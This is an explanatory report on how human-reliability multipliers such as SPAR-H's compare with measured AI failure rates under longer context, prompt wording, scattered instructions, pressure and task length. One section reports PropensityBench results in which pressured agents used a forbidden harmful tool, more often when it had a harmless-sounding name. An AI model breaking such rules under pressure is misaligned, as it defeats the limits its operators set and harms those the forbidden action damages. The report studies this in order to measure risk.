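In many tests, the question repeats words from the hidden fact, so a model can find the fact by matching them. The NoLiMa benchmark (2025) removes most of these matches. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

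*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering test. The last two columns, calculated from those scores, compare 32,000 tokens with 4,000:

| Test | Model | Accuracy at 4,000 | Accuracy at 32,000 | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
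| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 4.0% | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| QA-1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 77.0% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| QA-1 | Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 75.4% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Longer context increases the odds of failure more on NoLiMa than on QA-1, although the failure ratio is higher on QA-1. The failure ratio is misleading here because Qwen2.5-7B already fails 63% of NoLiMa questions at 4,000 tokens, so its ratio could not exceed 1.6 even if it failed every question at 32,000.

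### Length without distraction

Models can do worse on long texts even when they can find the relevant part. To test this, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted filler between the facts and the question. They separately checked whether models could recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 97% of problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler. Its accuracy on the exam fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with it.

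Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and in another test moved the facts next to the question. These are Llama's failure rates with 30,000 tokens of filler. The second task is to add three numbers from a list of 50.

| Filler | MMLU | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 4% |
| Essays between facts and question | 61.0% | 89% |
| Spaces between facts and question | 57.0% | 52% |
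| Spaces first, then facts and question together | 56.5% | 23% |

Blank filler and a better position each prevented many failures on the addition task but made little difference on MMLU, which suggests that length itself caused most of the loss in accuracy. Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the model's attention while keeping the facts just as far from the question, and Llama's MMLU accuracy still dropped by 21 points.

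Liu disputes this interpretation because neither blank nor hidden filler is neutral. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text as filler but only 36.0% with spaces. Hiding the filler creates a long gap between positions, which models don't encounter in training. In a simple retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler did not reduce accuracy when the model could see it. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the cause of Llama's losses at 30,000 tokens is still unclear.

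Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to competition from similar text. In the retrieval task, a model must find the code in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", which is hidden among filler text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With filler made of similar sentences, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Nearly all the measured loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. The text does not indicate which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence that neutral text is harmless in retrieval than that competing text confuses models.

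An effect attributed to length can come from something else that increases with it. In one set of texts, the average number of contradictory codes rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768 because longer texts had room for more sentences. If an analyst derived a length multiplier from texts like these and also applied a multiplier for contradictions, the analyst would count the effect of contradictions twice.

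The number of reasoning steps can be confounded with text length. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), longer proofs came with longer texts, and a regression attributed almost the whole effect on accuracy to length. The researchers then asked questions about the same text that required proofs of different depths, and found that accuracy fell with both length and depth.

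Irrelevant text can also make a model check its work less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed a long passage of Shakespeare before maths and science problems. All five models they tested wrote less reasoning, and accuracy usually fell. The researchers also cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let a model continue. The model stopped reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the extra text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it.

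### Ratios for two models and four tasks

Du and colleagues' essay experiment gives the fullest comparison of multipliers because it tests two models on four tasks at the same lengths. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. In the last two columns, the first figure compares 7,500 tokens of filler with no filler, and the second compares 30,000 tokens with no filler.

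| Task | Model | Failure rate, no filler | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Failure ratios | Odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Llama | 4.0% | 63.0% | 89.0% | 16; 22 | 41; 194 |
| Addition | Mistral | 32.0% | 76.0% | 98.0% | 2.4; 3.1 | 6.7; 104 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 12.2% | 17.6% | 24.5% | 1.4; 2.0 | 1.5; 2.3 |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 29.4% | 56.6% | 63.6% | 1.9; 2.2 | 3.1; 4.2 |
| MMLU | Llama | 36.8% | 58.2% | 61.0% | 1.6; 1.7 | 2.4; 2.7 |
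| MMLU | Mistral | 45.9% | 59.8% | 66.2% | 1.3; 1.4 | 1.8; 2.3 |
| HumanEval | Llama | 42.7% | 62.8% | 90.3% | 1.5; 2.1 | 2.3; 12.5 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 65.2% | 82.9% | 100% | 1.3; 1.5 | 2.6; infinite |

At 7,500 tokens, the odds ratios for GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval lie between 1.5 and 3.1. An odds ratio of 2 might be a reasonable estimate from those three alone, but it would predict a failure rate of about 8% for Llama's additions, where the observed rate was 63%. At 30,000 tokens, even the three benchmarks differ widely, with odds ratios from 2.3 to infinity.

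Some of these ratios are uncertain. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and in another test Llama's failure rate on additions without filler was 3% instead of 4%. Using 3% would raise the ratio at 7,500 tokens from 16 to 21. Mistral also recited far fewer MMLU problems correctly at 30,000 tokens, so some of its failures there may be failures to find the facts. But errors of this size can't explain a range from 1.3 to 16.

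Both models are small and old, and stronger ones responded differently. With 30,000 blank spaces, Llama failed on 52% of additions, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 failed on none. The newer models in the Shakespeare experiment also differed from each other. On a set of difficult science questions, the extra text multiplied gpt-oss-120b's odds of failure by 2.7 but did not change Gemini 3 Flash's.

Context length sometimes has a similar effect on closely related models. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with contexts of 256 and 2,048 tokens. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the longer context multiplied the odds of failure by 3.1 for GPT-4.1 and 2.9 for GPT-4.1-mini. On SQuAD, where the answer is a single span of text, the factors were 1.3 and 1.1. An engineer could perhaps apply a factor measured on one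 model to a smaller version of it on the same task, but not to another task.

Unrelated models show no such agreement. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often models invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. As context length grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air (a ratio of 3.7) and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B (a ratio of 1.3), although Llama's increase in percentage points was larger.

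### Frontier models in 2026

In the strongest models, length now has little effect on finding information. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MRCR, a demanding test, as tracing passages that refer to one another across a long text. For the version with eight such passages, at or near a million tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* listed scores in March 2026 of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

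GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the shorter texts and 3.7 points lower on texts twice as long. A multiplier can't account for this drop, because any multiple of a zero failure rate is still zero. An engineer would have to use a small nonzero base rate, estimated from the number of questions in the test.

Length still matters when the model has to compute something from the whole text. In GraphWalks, the text is a list of connections between points, and the model must find which points can be reached in a given number of steps or which ones link directly to a given point. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, as cited by Agentpedia, the model's score on the multi-step task fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. It still scored 97.5 on the direct-link task at a million tokens.

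In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on tasks that require keeping track of changes, such as where a ball is after someone has swapped the cups many times. A single missed swap can make the answer wrong. At 512,000 tokens, frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 found facts almost perfectly, but on three of the six tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guessing rules. The researchers told the models not to rely on code, so an agent that can run a program might do much better. They did not test GPT-6 Astra.

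How quickly performance declines also depends on the model. Yen and colleagues combined the tracking scores into a scale measured in standard deviations above the average of all their results. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost level, at 2.07, 2.04 and 2.04. At 128,000 they were at 1.28, 0.82 and 0.52, a difference that a test on short texts would not have shown. Among open models, Qwen3.5-35B scored 78.3 on GraphWalks at both lengths, while Gemma-4-31B fell from 75.1 to 42.7.

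Some reported declines may come from the test setup. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on texts of up to a million tokens and cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 when they extended the range of text lengths from 128,000 tokens to a million. *Long Context Benchmarks* puts that model's limit at 256,000 tokens, so the cuts may have removed the needed passages from the longest texts. For a risk analysis, a document that exceeds the model's limit is a separate failure with its own remedies, such as rejecting or splitting the file.

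### Comparison with a poor display

SPAR-H's factor for ergonomics and displays also concerns picking out the right signal, and it gives a poor display a multiplier of 10 for every task. Llama's failure ratios for the same 7,500 tokens of essays ranged from 1.4 to 16 across tasks, so a fixed multiplier would be far too high for one task or far too low for another.

CREAM varies a factor's effect by mental function, but it gives a bad interface more weight for observation than for interpretation. For frontier models, context length would need more weight for interpretation, because it now barely affects their ability to find a fact but still affects the conclusions they draw from many facts.

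The human methods also distinguish a crowded display from a misleading one, such as the false valve reading at Halden. A claim file with two conflicting amounts is more like the misleading display. An insurer could have software flag such files before the model reads them, and measure the model's failure rate on them separately from its rate on files that are merely long.

Designers can also shorten the prompt from which the model answers. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from a new prompt containing only those facts. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original text, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The copying step is a new component, so an insurer that adds it must measure the effect of length again, including how often the step leaves something out.

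## Prompt wording, missing instructions and pressure

After deciding how much text its model reads, an insurer has to write the instructions. It can word them in many ways, leave details for later, or add that the claim is urgent. SPAR-H has a factor for missing or incomplete procedures and another for stress. None of the three human methods has a factor for wording itself, presumably because a trained operator responds the same way to "close the valve" and "shut the valve".

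### Wording and the way answers are scored

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's format caused large swings in accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a format change, relabelling the answer options from letters to numbers, reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

Hua and colleagues suspected that scoring methods were causing the variation in accuracy between prompts. Many tests score the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options rather than the answer it writes. Others look for an exact string, so a correct synonym counts as wrong. The researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. Under the older scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on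 ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so most of the variation came from the scoring.

Individual answers can still change when the average is stable. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. At least one template changed the result on the other 27%, although Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. The consistent share was 88% on a test of short factual questions but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that models gave two or more different answers to 15% to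 30% of questions when the wording changed.

The two findings are compatible because changes on individual questions cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the questions that annotators checked changed result at least once. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each new wording decides the results of 140 of them by coin toss while the rest never change. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6 questions. That is 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.5 measured for Gemma-2-9B.

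### Right once and right every time

A test that requires every answer to be right exposes these changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 86%, and the best of them reached 92%.

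Wording accounts for only part of that drop. A model that fails at random 3% of the time, whatever the wording, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97^4). The variants change objects or layout as well as wording, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in testing, so the scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

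*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* isolates the effect of wording better. The researchers gave 15 models five paraphrases of every task and found that sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models, although most handled deliberately broken tools well. Their measure is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. Because of the cap, the measure cannot show whether rewording lowers accuracy overall. If rewording lowers one agent's accuracy from 80% to 76% and raises another's from 80% to 84%, their scores are 0.95 and 1. The average score of 0.975 suggests a small loss, although average accuracy has not changed.

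### Wording as variance

A multiplier is useful only if a condition usually moves the failure rate in one direction. Suppose a new wording doubles the odds of failure on half the questions and halves them on the other half. The typical multiplier is 1, which would make wording look irrelevant. Any other value would be wrong for at least half the questions.

An analyst can instead add a random term:

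log-odds of failure = log-odds for the task + wording term

The wording term averages zero, and its standard deviation measures how much wording matters. With a standard deviation of 0.7, a wording one standard deviation from the mean roughly doubles or halves the odds of failure, since exp(0.7) is about 2. If the median failure rate across wordings is 2%, about 95% of wordings give a rate between 0.5% and 7.4%. The average rate is higher than the median, at about 2.5%, because bad wordings add more failures than good ones remove.

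How the analyst uses this spread depends on who writes the prompt. If policyholders type their own questions, the wording changes with every run, and the failure rate over many runs settles near 2.5%. If the insurer writes one prompt and uses it for every file, its failure rate could be 0.5% or 7.4% throughout. A bad prompt then raises the failure rate on all the files together, much as the alarm flood degraded both the filter and the operator. The insurer can remove most of this uncertainty by measuring the failure rate with the exact prompt it will use, and measuring it again whenever someone edits the prompt. Attackers have to be analyzed separately because they search for the worst wording instead of drawing one at random.

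Testing a single wording also gives a poor picture of which tasks are hard. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports results for 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions under 32 setups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It scores how reliably one setup identified the hard questions, where 1 means that all setups agree on which questions are hard. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 across the models. On three other benchmarks, averaging over all 32 setups raised the score to at least 0.91 wherever a single setup had reached 0.2. An insurer that wants to know which kinds of claim its model misreads should therefore test several wordings, even if it plans to use only one.

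### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Missing instructions have a closer human counterpart in SPAR-H, which multiplies the human error probability by 20 when a procedure is incomplete and by 50 when it is missing. People who use a language model often start with an incomplete request and supply the rest later, so the instructions end up complete but scattered across messages.

To measure the effect of spreading an instruction over several messages, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the first message asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of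 task, with ten runs for each instruction, and compared the results with those for the complete instruction in a single message.

Models performed 39% worse on average when an instruction was split across several messages, and every model did worse on every task. They kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the split itself did not cause the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, performance also fell when the instruction was divided between just two messages.

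The table compares failure rates for complete and scattered instructions on the four tasks scored as right or wrong. The odds ratios in brackets are calculated from those rates.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 73% to 78% (1.4) | 22% to 34% (1.9) | 3% to 32% (18) |
| Write a database query | 36% to 74% (5.1) | 6% to 65% (29) | 3% to 56% (46) |
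| Call software functions | 17% to 55% (5.8) | 5% to 67% (42) | 2% to 64% (78) |
| Solve a maths problem | 36% to 63% (3.0) | 15% to 30% (2.5) | 10% to 36% (5.1) |

The effect of scattered instructions, unlike that of wording, is consistent in direction, so a multiplier could in principle describe it. But the odds ratios range from 1.4 to 78. Applying SPAR-H's multiplier of 20 to the odds would predict that Claude fails on 85% of the Python functions, when it failed on 34%, and that Gemini fails on 36% of the database queries, when it failed on 56%.

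### Lost ability or lost consistency

Laban and Hayashi distinguish a model's aptitude on an instruction, which they define as the 90th percentile of its scores over ten runs, from its unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Scattering the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models could mostly still do the tasks but did them much less consistently.

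The split between aptitude and unreliability is less clear-cut for tasks that a model either passes or fails. A model that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a 90th percentile score of 100 and a 10th percentile score of 0, and so does a model that succeeds in only two of ten. Both count as having full aptitude and maximum unreliability, although the second fails four times as often. A risk analyst should therefore use the failure rate itself. The split is still useful for choosing a remedy, because retrying can work only if the model sometimes succeeds.

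With the settings that make output as repeatable as possible, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of around 30 points between good and bad runs. Laban and Hayashi attribute the failures to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then building on their own wrong answers.

Newer models have the same weakness, sometimes to a greater degree. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using a scale from 0 to 1. The older GPT-4o lost 0.193 when the instructions were scattered. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less (0.137 and 0.164), but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B lost more (0.211 and 0.224). Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a good result with complete instructions doesn't guarantee a good one with scattered instructions.

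The loss was smaller when models could search a collection of documents. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on 750 questions that require combining several facts. Answer quality fell by 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points out of 100. Gemma-4-31B's average score fell by just 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled, a change that the average alone would not show.

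Some of that loss came from the wording of the question rather than from the conversation. With keyword search, rewriting the question as a list of clues in one message lowered quality by 11.7 points because the search returned worse documents. Sending the clues one at a time recovered 5.2 of those points because each message triggered a new search. A single multiplier for scattered instructions would combine these opposite effects, and it would change if the insurer replaced its search software.

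Training can also change the size of the effect. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that performance fell by at least 31% in models trained without its method, and that the method recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. A multiplier measured before such training would be far too high afterwards.

### Starting again with a clean prompt

A simple remedy, repeating all the pieces in a final message, only partly works. When Laban and Hayashi tried it, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59 to 77, but it scored 91 when it received the same pieces as a list in a new conversation. The final message contained the same information in both cases, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering the score. An insurer could have software collect the customer's answers and send them to the model in a new conversation.

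A model's own earlier replies may contribute to its later failures. Li and colleagues replaced all of those replies with the single word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The overall failure rate fell from 31% to 25%. Repeating the word until each reply had its original length gave almost the same average benefit, so shorter context does not explain the change.

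Deleting earlier replies raises scores on some tasks and lowers them on others. The average score rose by 0.223 for calling software functions and fell by 0.133 for writing code, where earlier drafts may contain work worth keeping. Some of the reversals are probably ordinary variation between runs. When Li and colleagues changed one reply at a time and repeated 60 of the changes with the largest effects, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. An engineer could measure the effect separately for each task, but a single multiplier for "earlier replies present" would be in the wrong direction for some tasks.

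### Pressure to break a rule

Prompts can also contain deadlines, threats or offers of a reward, which resemble the conditions that SPAR-H rates as stress. Such pressure could affect accuracy on ordinary questions. If it raised accuracy on some and lowered it on others, the analyst could treat it as variance, as with wording. Pressure could also lead an agent to break a rule to finish its task. The closest human counterpart to that is HEART's condition for incentives to use more dangerous procedures, which has a maximum multiplier of 2.

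*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured rule-breaking in 979 simulated scenarios. Each gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error comes from the software behind the tool. Up to twelve increasingly urgent messages then press the agent to finish, using one of six kinds of pressure, such as lack of time, financial loss or a threat to the agent's own survival.

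All six kinds of pressure increased the use of the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of the models tested, used it in 79% of cases under pressure. When the researchers gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept the same descriptions and warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini's use of them rose from 15.8% to 59.3% of cases. Other models also used the renamed tools more often. The effect is in a consistent direction because the original name was itself a warning. Chapanis's rubber wheel and wedge likewise worked by making two cockpit controls easy to tell apart.

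These percentages apply only after the safe route has failed, so they belong on a branch of an event tree. If the safe tool fails under this kind of pressure in one task out of 1,000, an agent that then breaks the rule 79% of the time does so in 0.079% of all tasks. As with ATHEANA's error-forcing contexts, the overall estimate depends as much on how often the situation arises as on what the agent does in it.

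Each message also gives the agent another chance to break the rule. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the harmful tool after each message would use it at least once in 46% of 12-message runs, even if the growing urgency had no effect. To calculate a multiplier for pressure from these results, researchers would need to compare them with runs in which the safe tool fails just as often and the agent receives the same number of neutral messages.

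## Task length and reasoning budget as counterparts of available time

SPAR-H's available-time factor compares the time a crew has with the time the task needs. For an AI component, task length corresponds to the time needed, because a longer task takes more work. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens a model may use to work on a problem before it answers, and it corresponds to the time available because it limits how much work the model can do.

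Unlike a shortage of available time, task length can cause failures even without a deadline, because a longer task has more steps that can go wrong. SPAR-H does not account for this and assigns the same nominal error rate to a five-minute action and a five-hour one.

### Timing the tasks on people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

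log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither is the time the agent spends working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them separately.

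The curve assumes that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, quotes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Between those lengths, about two doublings apart, its odds of failure rose from 0.25 to 1, so each doubling multiplied them by about 2. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted similar curves to METR's older set of tasks, and the slopes imply factors of 2.1 for o3 and 2.2 for GPT-5.

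These factors agree far more closely than the odds ratios for context length or scattered instructions. But all three models were tested on much the same tasks, and fitting a curve with a constant factor built in will give a constant factor even if the real effect varies with task length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length has the same effect and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the AI barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single odds ratio per doubling would overstate the effect of length between 2 and 30 minutes and understate it for longer tasks.

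### Horizons of a working week

By early 2026, the 50% horizon had grown from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test has few very long tasks, the human times for many of those are guesses, and the best models now solve nearly everything in the test. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

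In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new set of tasks includes longer ones, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

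ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Any model's horizon, which a risk analyst needs, is therefore much less certain than the trend.

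The estimated 80% horizon can also fall when an agent improves on very long tasks. METR (2026) explained in January that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. Improvement on very long tasks flattens the curve, which can make the agent look worse on short ones. Details of the fitting also matter more as models approach the limits of the test. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

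Horizons measured on real work are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with internal data from two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes. Naam extrapolated the METR-based figures from scores on another index, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check.

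Success rates also depend on the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An insurer could not use a horizon from either source to predict failures on its claims, even if it knew how long a person takes to process each claim.

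### A constant chance of failure per minute

Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Suppose an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human time. The rate of failure per unit of length is called the hazard, written λ. If we divide a task of length T into n equal pieces, the chance of failing in each piece is about λT/n, and the agent has to get through all of them:

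P(success) = (1 − λT/n)^n

As the pieces get smaller and n grows, this approaches

P(success) = exp(−λT)

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's probability of success. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is therefore a half-life. An agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

For an agent that fails 2% of tasks of length 1, λ is −ln(0.98), or about 0.0202. Longer tasks give these results:

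| Length | Success | Failure | Failure ratio to length 1 | Odds ratio to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 9.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 43 | 320 |

A hundredfold increase in task length multiplies the failure probability by only 43, because the probability can't exceed 1, and multiplies the odds of failure by 320. The multiplier for each tenfold increase isn't constant on either scale. For the odds, it is 11 for the first tenfold increase and 29 for the second.

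Task length has a constant multiplicative effect on the cumulative hazard, −ln P(success), which equals λT in Ord's formula. For a task ten times as long, an analyst could multiply the cumulative hazard by ten and convert the result back to a probability. The factor by which the failure probability rises still depends on the base rate. Under the same formula, an agent that fails 2% of tasks of length 1 fails about 18% of those of length 10, a ratio of 9.1, while an agent that fails 20% of the shorter tasks fails 89% of the longer ones, a ratio of 4.5.

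Ord suggests that the rule holds because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. If so, agents must be poor at recovering from mistakes. His curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

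People did not fit the rule as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

### Curves that agree in the middle

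Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with length:

P(success) = exp(−(T/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard model.

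Results on real work also seem to contradict a constant hazard. OpenAI's estimates cover tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. If the longer tasks typically take twice as long, then under a constant hazard their success rate should be the square of the rate for the shorter ones.

| Month in 2026 | Success at 2–4 hours | Predicted at 4–8 hours | OpenAI's estimate at 4–8 hours |
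|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Agents did much better on the longer tasks than predicted. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give agents and may choose long tasks that suit an agent.

Hamilton could not tell whether the Weibull curve was better than METR's logistic curve, as each was the better fit for seven models. The choice of curve matters little near the middle of the data but a great deal for short tasks, where a safety engineer would want an agent to work. The curves below all have a 50% horizon of one hour. The second assumes that each doubling of task length doubles the odds of failure, and the third uses a κ of 0.6.

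| Curve | Success on a 4-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Logistic | 20% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree on the four-hour task but differ by a factor of 12 on the 99% horizon. Using the fitted curves, Ord estimates a factor of 20 and calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. An insurer that needs 99% reliability should therefore measure failures on short tasks directly, with many tasks and runs, instead of reading the failure rate off a curve that METR fitted mainly to find the midpoint.

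### A falling hazard that may be an illusion

The average hazard can fall even if the hazard does not fall within any task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per hour of task length, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance per hour.

| Length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
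|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 25% | 61.5% | 17.4% |
| 3 hours | 97% | 12.5% | 54.8% | 11.0% |

The apparent hazard falls by more than half because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving successes mostly on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao has since proved more generally that if each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2 or less, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards. It could also come from tasks with rising hazards, so the curve alone can't show what happens within a task.

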